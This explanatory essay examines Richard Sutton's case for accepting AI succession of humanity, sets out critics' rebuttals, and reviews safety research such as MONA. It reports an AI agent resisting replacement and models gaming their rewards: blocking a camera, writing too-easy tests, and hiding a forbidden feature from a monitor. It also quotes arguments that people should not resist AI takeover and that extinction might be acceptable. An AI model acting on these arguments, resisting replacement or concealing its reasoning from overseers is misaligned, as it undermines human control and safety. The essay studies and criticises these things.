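| Attitude | What the person thinks |
|---|---|
| Predicting it | Succession will happen |
| Accepting it | People shouldn't try to stop it |
| Welcoming it | It would be a good thing |
| Indifference to human survival | It doesn't matter whether people are still around afterwards |

A person can hold one of these without the others. Byrnes expects machines that could run the world by themselves to arrive sooner or later, but he doesn't welcome this, because nobody yet knows how to make them care about people. Humanity could also survive succession, much as parents may live comfortably for decades after handing over a family business. People would then depend on how the machines treated them.

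### Sutton's statements in 2023

In March 2023, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* quoted Sutton's view that the development of superhuman AI will be "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad", and called such views deeply alarming. The quotation alone shows how large a change Sutton expected, but not whether he wanted people to survive it.

Sutton argued in a discussion at a University of Toronto conference that year that granting autonomy to advanced AI agents may one day be desirable, and even necessary, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* This is weaker than arguing for succession, since a manager can let an employee work unsupervised without handing over the company.

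He went further in a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. A copy of his list of talks on the blog fishpoint dates it to 7 July 2023. According to *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), he told the audience not to fear or resist succession. "We should embrace it and prepare for it," he said, and asked why anyone would want more intelligent beings "kept subservient to us".

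That is more than a prediction, since someone can think an outcome is inevitable without embracing it. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics* calls Sutton a collaborationist, a term for someone who helps a wartime enemy, and complains that he gained a partnership with Keen Technologies when people should have shunned him. The label fits his advice not to resist, but the passage it's based on doesn't mention killing people or letting them die out.

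### The exchange with Byrnes

In April 2025, Byrnes ended *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* with a discussion of Sutton's broader views. He quoted a recent talk in which Sutton asked whether AIs were really threatening anyone and said, "They don't even exist yet." Sutton suggested that people might be treating AIs as an unknown "other" and assuming they would be terrible and refuse to cooperate.

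Byrnes answered that people can reason about machines that don't exist yet, as Silver and Sutton do in their paper. He added that many Native Americans helped and allied with Europeans, who later broke their treaties. The Europeans would have gained from peaceful trade, but they gained more by killing or enslaving people and taking their property. Working-age adults could do the same to their retired parents, but they don't because they like having them around. Byrnes thinks the outcome with AI would similarly depend on whether the AIs cared about people.

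He then considered whether Sutton was hoping for human extinction. Sutton had denied "arguing in favor of human extinction", but Byrnes thought he had also described extinction as a likely part of the future he hoped for. To reconcile the two, Byrnes suggested that Sutton sees only two options:

- build superintelligence as fast as possible, which may well lead to human extinction
- prevent anyone from ever building it, which would take a permanent worldwide dictatorship

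If Sutton prefers the first option but counts extinction as one of its drawbacks, he can hope for that future without favouring extinction. Byrnes concluded that Sutton is "mistaken rather than omnicidal", meaning that Sutton doesn't want to kill everyone. Byrnes also called the choice a false one, because developers could try to build a superintelligence that treats people well. By 25 April, Sutton had replied on X and Byrnes had answered with his own thread.

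Byrnes's explanation is a charitable guess at what Sutton believes. It fits Sutton's opposition to central control, which he repeated in several later talks. But it fits less well with his interview with Patel that September, when he said succession could go well or badly and people should try to make the future good.

### The Age of Design

At Upper Bound, a conference held by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), Sutton gave his first large public talk since receiving the Turing Award. The title of Amii's recording, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), combines the theme of his paper with Silver and the idea of an age of design, which he explained to Patel.

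Sutton said that people, animals and plants are replicators, which can be copied without being understood. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. But he said engineers who design an intelligent machine would understand it, so they could change it in more ways and at different speeds, and the machines could then design other machines. Sutton regards this shift from replication to design as one of four great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life, and thinks people should be proud of bringing it about. His description doesn't fit today's neural networks very well, because developers design the training process but often can't explain what a network has learned.

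Sutton's political views also help explain his attitude to succession. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes his position in 2025. It also puts the chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, will exist at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

In a speech that September, Sutton said that people feared AI partly because it had become highly politicised. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he proposed "decentralized cooperation" as a more robust alternative to a common purpose. He seems to mean that people and AIs with different goals would work together where it benefited them, without an authority deciding what they should all want.

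### Good outcomes, bad outcomes and entitlement

Sutton gave his fullest account of succession in the interview with Patel, where he argued in four parts that succession by AIs or augmented humans is inevitable. He said the outcome could be good or bad, and that he was trying to be realistic and work out how people should feel about it.

He encouraged people to think positively about AI succeeding humanity. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, he said, so understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also thought people could choose to see AIs either as offspring whose achievements they should celebrate or as outsiders who should horrify them.

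Patel accepted that succession was coming but didn't think kinship was enough to make people comfortable with it. The Nazis were human, he said, and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad", which made him open to change. Patel answered that a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s would still have wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed.

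Sutton agreed that people should be concerned about the future but wanted them to recognise their limits. He warned against a "feeling of entitlement", the idea that people should always have a good position because they were here first. He thought it more appropriate for people to work towards their own goals and look after their families, since they have much more control over those things than over the universe. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go the way one person wants, because people who want different futures will end up in conflict.

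Patel suggested that people could at least give AIs good values, as parents do with children. He meant qualities such as honesty and a refusal to pursue harmful goals, not a detailed plan for their lives. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. He then suggested the principle that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called very important.

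This principle would rule out a violent takeover, so Sutton doesn't welcome every kind of succession. But he didn't say whose consent a voluntary succession would need, or what should happen if some people refused.

### Would Sutton accept extinction?

In October 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* published an essay by David A. Price about people in AI whom he called "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* explains that Price already knew of two camps, optimists who thought AI would be easy to align and "doomers" who wanted to call a halt. The Cheerful Apocalyptics were a third camp, who saw no problem with AI replacing people. Futurism describes Sutton as their distinguished advocate.

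In extracts published in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs with children and asked Price whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", and that most species go extinct eventually. He called people the most interesting part of the universe at present, but could imagine that changing. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK".

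This remark comes closer to indifference to human survival than any other Sutton has published. It isn't quite indifference, because he accepted extinction only if people were holding the universe back, and an indifferent person wouldn't need a reason. The remark is also consistent with his denial in April, because someone can accept extinction in an imagined case without arguing for it.

Even so, the condition offers people little protection. Sutton was answering a question about AIs that had decided to kill everyone, and he didn't say who would judge whether people were holding the universe back. If the AIs judged this, people would have no say. He also didn't mention the principle he had given Patel, that change should be voluntary.

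### Sutton's statements in 2026

Sutton had not changed his position by February 2026, when he spoke at the University of California, Los Angeles. In his abstract for the talk, *The future of AI*, he called AI the "inevitable next big step" in the development of the universe. On this view, he wrote, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also advised against centralised control "based on fear/safety", presenting safety more as a motive for control than as a goal.

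Sutton sounded more reassuring after founding Oak Lab in July. In the company's interview with Sequoia Capital, Alfred Lin asked whether people would become irrelevant if everything went right. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton said, adding that the world would become even more exciting and interesting for people. He joked that large language models might be the ones at risk.

Sutton's answer was brief, and he mentioned in the same conversation that he had talked to his hosts about investing that day, so he had a reason to be reassuring. His answer also doesn't contradict his earlier statements, because people could lead interesting lives in a world controlled by AIs, just as citizens can in a country where they have little influence over the government.

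### Others who have welcomed machine successors

The idea is older than Sutton's talks. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined intelligent machines displacing humanity, and thought people could take pride in them as descendants. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* quotes Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, as saying "In the long run, humans will not remain the crown of creation". That statement by itself is a prediction, but the paper includes him among people who think an AI takeover is natural, inevitable or even desirable.

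According to the book *Life 3.0*, which Price's essay cites, Google co-founder Larry Page argued passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that few people hold such beliefs, but that those who do are in very influential positions.

Advocates of succession also disagree about what would make it acceptable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some of them, such as the podcast host Daniel Faggella, explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but objects that even they remain open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. Faggella asks his guests what would make an AI a "worthy successor", which implies that some successors would be unworthy. He interviewed Sutton in the episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First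 Place*, whose title resembles Sutton's reply to Patel about how little most people control.

### Silver's position

Silver was Sutton's student and has written several papers with him, but that doesn't show he shares Sutton's views on succession. His best-known position on AI risk suggests a different view. He supported a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

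That is hard to reconcile with indifference to human survival. It doesn't show whether Silver would accept a peaceful succession that left people alive and well, because the statement is only about extinction. Byrnes thinks Silver is doing better than Sutton because Silver acknowledges the alignment problem, but he calls this "lip service" and says Silver hasn't put the kind of effort into safety that he put into AlphaGo. Byrnes doesn't accuse Silver of wanting AI to replace people.

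Silver later said that Ineffable should represent "the best of humanity", which suggests that he wants people to benefit from its AI. They could benefit whether or not they kept control of it.

### Does the technical proposal depend on succession?

Silver and Sutton's April 2025 paper takes no position on succession. They aim to let users steer an agent through feedback, which would keep people in charge if it worked. Sutton's comparison with a child who has an off button raises doubts about this kind of control, but he made it outside the paper, speaking for himself.

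The technical proposal doesn't depend on succession either. A developer could build an agent that learns continually from grounded rewards and still insist on being able to turn it off. Someone who welcomed machine successors could expect them to come from language models instead. A developer's view of succession could still affect how they use the technology. If an agent began to resist correction, a developer who wanted people to stay in control would have a strong reason to stop, while one who thought people shouldn't resist succession might carry on.

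## Do the arguments for accepting succession hold up?

Sutton argues in four steps that succession is inevitable, and he also gives reasons for welcoming it. Patel accepted all four steps when he interviewed Sutton, but still wanted to know what kind of future they would lead to. A modest version of each step is very likely true, but the conclusion depends on stronger versions, which are easier to doubt.

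| What Sutton says | What the conclusion needs |
|---|---|
| No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view | People will never jointly hold back |
| Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works | They will be able to build it in machines |
| They won't stop at human-level intelligence | They won't choose to stop, and nobody will make them |
| Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power | People won't keep control of machines more intelligent than they are |

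The claim about working out intelligence is the easiest to accept. Brains are physical systems, so there is no obvious reason engineers couldn't build something that does what a brain does. They may not need to understand how it works first, since developers already build capable neural networks they can't fully explain. There is also little reason to think that human ability is a natural limit, and AI has already surpassed it in Go. But going past human level is partly a choice, so it depends on whether people can agree to hold back.

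Sutton's conclusion also covers two very different futures, because he predicts succession by AIs or by "augmented humans". Augmented humans with better memories and longer lives might keep most of what people value today, while machines that had never learned from people might keep none of it. People may still be able to choose between these futures, even if one of them has to happen.

### What "inevitable" means without a date

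Sutton considers his four steps "clear and sure to happen". An argument with four premises needs every one of them to be very likely. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

If each of Sutton's steps had a 99% chance of happening, the combined chance would be about 96%. The steps aren't independent, because a world that failed to hold back at one stage would probably fail at the next. The combined chance is therefore higher than multiplying suggests, which makes the outcome likely but not inevitable.

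Sutton's prediction is also very hard to refute because his four steps include no date for when superintelligent agents would take over. According to NUS News, he expects such agents to take several decades to build, and longer if they are to design and replicate things without prompting.

| Chance each year | Within 25 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 99% | Almost 100% |
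| 1% | 22% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

If succession had a fixed 0.1% chance of happening each year, it would be almost certain in the very long run, but most people alive today would never see it. The chance might also fall. If it started at 1% a year and halved every ten years as people got better at preventing succession, the total chance over all future time would be only about 18%. Anyone who calls succession inevitable is therefore assuming that people can't keep lowering the chance. Even if people could only delay succession, a delay of a century would give researchers that much more time to learn how to make AIs care about people.

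### Can people agree to hold back?

Countries have restrained technologies even though, as Sutton rightly says, no authority governs humanity as a whole. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has joined, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Many countries have banned the cloning of human beings, and nobody has credibly claimed to have done it.

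Other cases are less encouraging. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. The nuclear agreements slowed the spread of the weapons but did not eliminate them. Restraint worked best for the ozone layer because industry could make substitutes at a reasonable cost, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might lose a large economic and military advantage. However, training the most capable systems takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor than a laboratory growing bacteria.

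In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. OpenAI had already paused some of its training. But CBS News reported later that month that President Trump had ruled out slowing AI development. These events show that some developers will consider slowing down, which Sutton's first step gives no reason to expect. They don't yet show that rival countries would agree to slow down, or keep an agreement long enough to prevent succession.

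Sutton's own campaigning suggests that such choices matter. BetaKit reports that in his 2025 talk at Upper Bound he criticised limits on computing power, efforts to align AIs to people's goals and letters calling for a pause, and compared them with tariffs, economic sanctions and controls on speech. He would have less reason to oppose these measures if nothing could affect whether succession happened. He could reply that they would do harm without changing the outcome, but then he would need to show that the harm outweighed the benefit of more time.

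### Would the most intelligent systems take power?

The most intelligent people don't usually have the most power. The physicists who designed the first nuclear weapons didn't get to decide how governments used them. Money, votes, laws and loyalty also affect who has power. Sutton's generalisation works better for large differences in intelligence, such as the one between people and chimpanzees, whose survival now depends mostly on human decisions.

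At the Toronto conference in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, questioned whether such differences lead to violence. Rifat quotes him as saying there are "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. The claim may be roughly right about deliberate extermination, but people have wiped out many species while pursuing other goals. For example, hunters killed the last Steller's sea cows for food within about 30 years of European explorers finding them.

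Sutton's fourth step also leaves out what the more intelligent beings want. Intelligence helps an agent get power if it seeks power, but a highly capable system might want people to remain in charge. Stronger parties can leave weaker ones alone, as in Byrnes's example of working adults who don't rob their retired parents. Yoshua Bengio is trying to build systems without dangerous motives. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he presented a design called Scientist AI, an honest predictor that he thinks could become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the design would be as sound in practice.

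One such system wouldn't settle the matter, because systems that wanted more power might still outgrow the rest. Suppose systems that serve people control 99% of all resources and increase them by 8% a year, while systems that seek power control 1% and grow by 10%. The two groups would be equal after t years, where

(1.10 / 1.08)ᵗ = 99, so t ≈ 250 years

If the power-seeking systems grew by 50% a year, they would catch up in 14 years. So even a small number of them could eventually dominate if nobody stopped them. But the systems that served people would start with nearly all the resources, and in the slower case they and the people they worked for would have a long time to notice and respond.

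AIs could also gain control without any of them seeking it. A company that let an AI make its decisions might do better than one that waited for a manager to approve each one, and its competitors would have to follow. Governments might do the same with their budgets and armies. People could end up with the formal right to overrule the AIs but no practical way to do it. If the AIs' values later drifted away from serving people, it would be too late to take back control. This is the best case for Sutton's fourth step, because it relies on ordinary competition rather than a hostile AI. But it involves a series of human decisions, and people could make some of them differently.

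### From predicting succession to welcoming it

Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't show that it was good. Everyone will die, but people still try to prevent early and painful deaths. Patel made a similar point about change. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both enormous changes, but someone could reasonably welcome one and dread the other.

Sutton accepted in that interview that succession could turn out well or badly. But in the abstract of his 2026 talk in Los Angeles, he writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". That conclusion doesn't follow, because if succession is certain but could still go badly, people should put their effort into making it go well.

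Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, identifies a related mistake in his 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. A supporter of succession may defend the cautious claim that some form of it could one day be desirable, then treat this as support for the much bolder claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody intervenes are good. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. A wiser humanity might choose to hand over control after centuries of thought, which would be very different from losing control to whichever company built the AI first.

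### The point of view of the universe

Sutton's most ambitious reason for welcoming succession is that his "age of design" would be the next great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He asked Patel to set aside the human point of view and take the universe's instead.

The sequence shows that designed minds would be important, but not that they would be good. An event that sterilised every planet would also begin a new stage of the universe, and nobody would have reason to be proud of causing it. Judging succession from the universe's point of view is also a problem. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) responds to such arguments that the universe doesn't assign value. Value is always value to someone, and people are valuable to themselves.

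Daniel Faggella, whose podcast asks what would make an AI a worthy successor, has a better argument. He gave it at a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. As Vox reports it, the argument has roughly three parts:

- conscious experience, and the moral value that comes with it, may be rarer and more precious than anything else that exists
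- people carry it now, like a torch carrying a flame, but may not be its best carriers
- if AI could spread it much further, and have experiences of bliss that people can't imagine, people should let it

Unlike Sutton's stages, this argument includes a standard for what would make the future good. It also avoids an arbitrary preference for human biology. If a machine could suffer or be happy, it would be hard to explain why its experiences didn't count just because it was made of silicon. The reply that value is always value to someone doesn't refute this point, since a conscious machine would be someone too.

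But Faggella's argument supports creating conscious machines much more strongly than it supports replacing people with them. People need only a tiny part of the universe, so if machines can spread consciousness to other stars, they can do so without ending it on Earth. The argument also depends on the machines being conscious, which nobody knows how to test. A successor that acted intelligently but felt nothing would leave a universe with no experience in it, the worst outcome by Faggella's standard.

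A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession* defends a more limited form of succession by comparing humanity with a forest. The reader would happily replace some poorer forests with a much better one, though not every forest, because variety has value too. This avoids maximising any single quantity, but people, unlike trees, have wishes about being replaced.

A researcher at a major AI company who attended Faggella's symposium told the Vox reporter he could accept human extinction because AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. This reasoning wouldn't apply to an agent that had learned without human data. Such an agent might know nothing of human literature, humour or love unless it had chosen to study them.

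### Are AIs like children?

Sutton also compares AIs with children. Kulveit quotes him as saying that parents guide and teach their children, who "ultimately" become "their own beings", and that AI will be no different. The comparison is appealing because most parents want their children to become independent, and some hope their children will surpass them.

Patel answered that kinship doesn't make successors good, since people would fear handing power to some future generations of humans. The comparison to children also leaves out most of what makes parents' trust reasonable. Children are usually born with social drives, take years to grow up, and depend on other people throughout their lives, whereas an AI might have no social drives, become powerful within months, and need nobody. Kulveit also points out that most people already think their actual children should inherit the future.

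Sutton's idea of an age of design further weakens the comparison between AIs and children. If designers come to understand the minds they make, as he expects, they will have far more influence over an AI's character than parents have over a child's. They will also be more responsible for how the AI turns out and have less excuse for not shaping it.

Patel's suggestion of teaching AIs good values is a middle course. Parents don't normally decide that a son must be president and a daughter must run Intel, but they do try to raise children who would behave reasonably in such positions. When Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach, Patel said he didn't think so, but that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

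Patel's answer is convincing, because values can't be left out. Whoever writes an agent's reward function decides what the agent will learn to pursue, even if that person has no theory of morality. An agent rewarded for profit isn't neutral about values. Disagreement about values is a good reason to avoid teaching AIs a detailed plan for the world, but most people agree that they don't want to be killed or deceived. Sutton's suggestion that change should be voluntary itself relies on a value, which would protect people only if the AIs shared it.

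Sutton has a stronger argument when he objects to creating intelligent beings and keeping them as slaves. Rifat reports that Sutton called this unethical at the 2023 conference and said it might be fitting to treat some AIs more as citizens than as tools, though not systems such as self-driving cars. If an AI had interests of its own, people would have good reason to take them into account. But citizens have to obey laws, and freeing someone doesn't require putting them in charge of everyone else. The concern might equally be a reason not to build such beings until people know how to treat them.

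### Humanity's record and its right to choose

Sutton's openness to change comes partly from his low opinion of the present world. He told Patel that humanity's track record was far from perfect, though perhaps the best there had been. Wars, cruelty and damage to other species are ample evidence of its faults. But a poor record shows only that a better future is possible, not that AIs would provide one, particularly if the people with that record design them.

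People can also improve without being replaced. Kulveit argues that human beings are still far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually and even more so collectively. He thinks they should improve first and leave any decision about a handover to their wiser descendants. Waiting has an advantage that an invented example makes clear. Score the present world 40 out of 100, a good successor 100 and a bad one 0. With even odds, the expected score after a handover is

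0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

This is better than 40, so someone who looked only at the averages would hand over control now. But if 50 years of research could raise the chance of a good successor to 90%, the expected score would be 90. Another 50 years at 40 would be a very small loss in a future that might last millions of years.

This matters because a handover might be impossible to reverse. A reply in the discussion of *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* cites experiments by Anthropic in which an AI agent resisted being replaced, even by a more capable model with the same goals. If an AI like that held power, nobody could replace it with a better one, so a flaw in its values could last indefinitely. Anyone who wants minds to keep improving, as Sutton does, has a reason to avoid this outcome.

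Sutton's remaining argument is that people aren't entitled to decide the whole future just because they were here first. This is partly right, because earlier generations would have been wrong to fix their customs permanently, and people alive today can't know what their descendants will value.

But building a successor also imposes one group's wishes on everyone else, and more permanently than asking that group to wait would impose on them. People who don't want machines to kill their families aren't trying to control the universe. Sutton told Patel that people should focus on local goals such as looking after their families, but parents can't look after their families if the wider future goes badly enough.

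Sutton's alternative, decentralised cooperation between people and AIs, works well when each side has something the other needs or can refuse to take part. But according to his fourth step, AIs would gain an increasing share of resources and power, leaving people with less to bargain with. Unless the AIs cared about people, cooperation would then last only as long as it benefited the AIs. BetaKit reports that Sutton told his Upper Bound audience that people often "suck" at cooperation.

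### Between a race and a dictatorship

Byrnes thinks Sutton has in mind a choice between a race to superintelligence and a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which Byrnes calls an "outrageously false dichotomy". Sutton hasn't put the choice in those words, but his Upper Bound talk gives this reading some support, because he grouped pauses, limits on computing power and alignment together as forms of centralised control. The three have little in common, and a company can align its own AI without any government telling it to.

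There are several options between the two extremes. Governments could delay the most dangerous systems and allow the rest, as they do with new drugs. Countries could agree on a limit for a fixed period and then reconsider it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that nobody can win a race to build artificial general intelligence and calls for steps to keep the future human. Such measures would need laws and inspections, which countries also used to protect the ozone layer without a dictatorship.

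Byrnes would prefer to build a superintelligence that treats people well. This belongs on the list of options, but he says that nobody has a plan for such a system and that one may not exist. He adds that developers could ignore a good plan, carry it out badly or abandon it in a race. The false-choice objection therefore succeeds against Sutton, but it makes restraint more important, because without a delay the only systems ready in time may be unsafe.

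### Why the idea might spread

In his essay, Kulveit asks why people come to believe that AI should succeed humanity, whether or not it should. He treats ideas as competing for people's minds, and thinks one way they spread is by relieving an uncomfortable conflict between other beliefs. For example, someone who develops AI may want to be a good person but know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic. Most people have also learned to think of technological progress as good, yet the prospect of becoming obsolete is sad and extinction is frightening.

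If succession is a noble next step, all of this discomfort disappears, because the developer is then a hero on the right side of history and the future will be good. Kulveit describes the ideas people use to build such a view, and Sutton's case contains several of them.

| Type of idea | How it relieves discomfort | Sutton's version |
|---|---|---|
| People aren't so valuable | There is less to lose | Humanity's record is "far from perfect" |
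| The successor deserves to inherit | The loss becomes a gift | AIs are offspring |
| Nobody can prevent it | Nobody is to blame | Succession is inevitable |

Kulveit thinks the belief is false and dangerous, but he accepts that explaining why it spreads doesn't refute it. The same kind of explanation works for other beliefs. People who campaign against AI can also see themselves as heroes, and a developer who thinks the risks are small is spared the same discomfort. The theory therefore gives people good reason to check their own motives, but it is weak grounds for dismissing someone else's argument.

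It also fits some people better than others. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest close to the companies developing AI and as powerful systems approach. The laboratory staff at Faggella's symposium fit this, although people who accept such an invitation aren't typical of their colleagues. Hans Moravec and Sutton fit less well. Moravec welcomed machine successors in 1988, when the systems he had in mind were a distant prospect. Sutton expects such systems to take decades, and he seems more excited than distressed by the subject.

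The essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* predicts that losing control to AI "will probably feel fine", because people will develop a culture that explains why it is right. If so, people's consent to succession at the time wouldn't be enough, because AIs might have shaped the beliefs that led them to consent. Sutton's condition that change be voluntary would then offer less protection than it seems to.

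### Does a designer's attitude matter for safety?

A designer who accepts succession could make different decisions from one who wants people to stay in control, even with the same algorithm. The difference would be clearest when safety took extra time or reduced performance.

| Decision | Wants people to stay in control | Accepts succession |
|---|---|---|
| What to research first | How to specify goals and keep an agent correctable | How to make an agent more capable |
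| An agent resists a change to its goals | Stop and find the cause | Possibly treat it as a sign of independence |
| A rule would delay release | Weigh the delay against the added safety | Possibly oppose the rule as control based on fear |

There is some evidence that Sutton's priorities resemble the right-hand column. The abstract of *The Oak Architecture* lists four requirements for true intelligence: agents that learn continually, world models and planning, high-level knowledge that an agent can learn, and a way of learning how to generalise. None of them is about giving an agent safe goals. Sutton and Javed also explained Oak Lab's plans at length to Sequoia Capital without discussing safety, though their hosts barely asked about it. This is weak evidence of what the new company will do, since it comes from a research abstract and a friendly interview.

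This also doesn't show that Sutton's attitude to succession is the cause. Shortly after winning the Turing Award, he told BetaKit that people who predict disaster from AI are "out of line" and that their concerns are overblown. Anyone who believed that would spend little time on safety, whatever they thought about machine successors.

Silver is a useful comparison because he has publicly treated extinction as a risk to reduce. That attitude doesn't seem to have made his technical work safer than Sutton's, since they co-wrote the paper that sketches how an agent would get its goals. Byrnes concludes from the sketch's flaws that both are "not actually trying". That is harsh, given that the sketch is short and they say more research is needed. Still, Silver's case suggests that wanting people to survive isn't enough to make a researcher work out how they would.

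A designer who welcomed succession would still need to solve some safety problems. Sutton told Patel that an AI that absorbed knowledge from its own copies might take in viruses or hidden goals that could "warp" or even destroy it. Sutton and Javed also want an agent that keeps its knowledge coherent as it learns and doesn't drift into what Sutton called "crazy land". Research on these problems could make agents more predictable for everyone. But it would protect an agent's goals from corruption whether or not they were good for people, so an agent that started with the wrong goal would be harder to correct.

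## What could make such agents safer?

Researchers have several ideas for making a bad goal less likely or less dangerous. Developers could find a better reward function, limit how far ahead an agent plans, keep it close to human behaviour, or build a system that has no goals. Governments could also forbid the most dangerous agents. Most of these ideas would leave agents less free to discover new strategies, and that freedom is what attracts Silver and Sutton to learning from experience.

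### Rewards modelled on human social drives

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet reversing the reward for winning would turn a program that is superhuman at the board game Reversi into one that is superhuman at losing it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where many researchers study how rewards change the brain and almost none study the brain's reward function.

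A companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, sets out Byrnes's ideas so far. Almost all existing reward functions depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world, so an undetected lie earns at least as much reward as the truth. Byrnes thinks human social drives work differently because they respond partly to what a person is thinking. People can feel proud just from imagining a friend's approval, or upset about the suffering of a friend who is far away.

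Byrnes explains the mechanism using the example of a spider. Evolution could build a brain that reacts badly to the sight of a big spider, but not one that directly detects a spider nearby and out of view. If only the sight triggered the bad feeling, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this because part of it learns that seeing a spider and knowing one is nearby are similar, and triggers the bad feeling in both situations. An AI with a reward like this might lose reward for knowing that its user was suffering, even if it had hidden the evidence from every sensor.

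To base the reward partly on the agent's thoughts, developers would need to read some of those thoughts from its network. Training could then favour harmful thoughts that the reading method missed, just as rewarding a language model for harmless-looking reasoning can make that reasoning a less accurate account of how the model reaches its answers. Byrnes suggests limiting how closely training fits the agent's desires to the reward, because a perfect fit would include the reward's mistakes. But he considers stopping this learning at a fixed time too crude, and an agent whose desires no longer changed might apply them badly in new situations.

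He has also sketched a paperclip-making agent that people could still correct. It would choose a plan that scored well both on making many paperclips and on keeping people in control throughout. A plan to seize power for ten years and then return it would fail, even though people would end up in control. The drawback is that the agent would have to reject some of the plans that made the most paperclips. The sketch also depends on the agent having learned the right concept of control, which is much of the original problem.

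Byrnes describes his account of the brain as a set of hypotheses that need experimental data. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he wrote that "as of now I don't have any good plan".

Readers questioned part of Byrnes's case for expecting this kind of AI. He had contrasted a person, who learns to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. One reader replied that people start with years of experience of the world, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human abilities. Another pointed out that developers also use reinforcement learning to shape language models. So research on reward functions would be useful even if Byrnes is wrong about which kind of AI comes next.

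### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers may be able to prevent some cheating without a perfect reward function. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method they developed at Google DeepMind, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It changes what training maximises at each step:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

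MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval

The overseer, either a person or a model standing in for one, judges how useful each step is likely to be later. The agent can therefore learn to take steps that help later, but only when the overseer can see why they would. The agent isn't rewarded for what actually happens afterwards, so training gives it no reason to prepare a trick now that it would benefit from later.

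In one test, an agent had to push a block into a hole. It earned 1 for each block and lost 0.01 for each move, and a camera ended the game as soon as it saw a block go in. The agent could also block the camera's view and then score twice. If honest play took 10 moves and the trick took 30, the totals would be

honest play: 1 − 0.10 = 0.90

blocking the camera: 2 − 0.30 = 1.70

An ordinary agent learns the trick because the reward for the second block outweighs the penalty for the extra moves. Under MONA, a move towards the camera brings an immediate penalty of 0.01, and the overseer has no reason to approve of it.

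The other two tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on tasks with two steps.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote tests that were correct but too easy, and programs that did little more than pass them | Wrote programs that did better on hidden tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hid the nationality in the summary and used it | Decided without it |
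| Push one block into a hole | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Scored once |

In the loan test, the researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model's output never mentioned nationality, so a monitor looking for such mentions found nothing wrong. But the model described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and described the same finances with more doubt when the researchers changed only her nationality to English. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and its output still hid nationality's influence, so the monitor's penalty may not have caused the hiding.

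MONA stopped working when approval depended on results. In one version, a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision from the agent's summary, and the quality of that decision determined the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summary.

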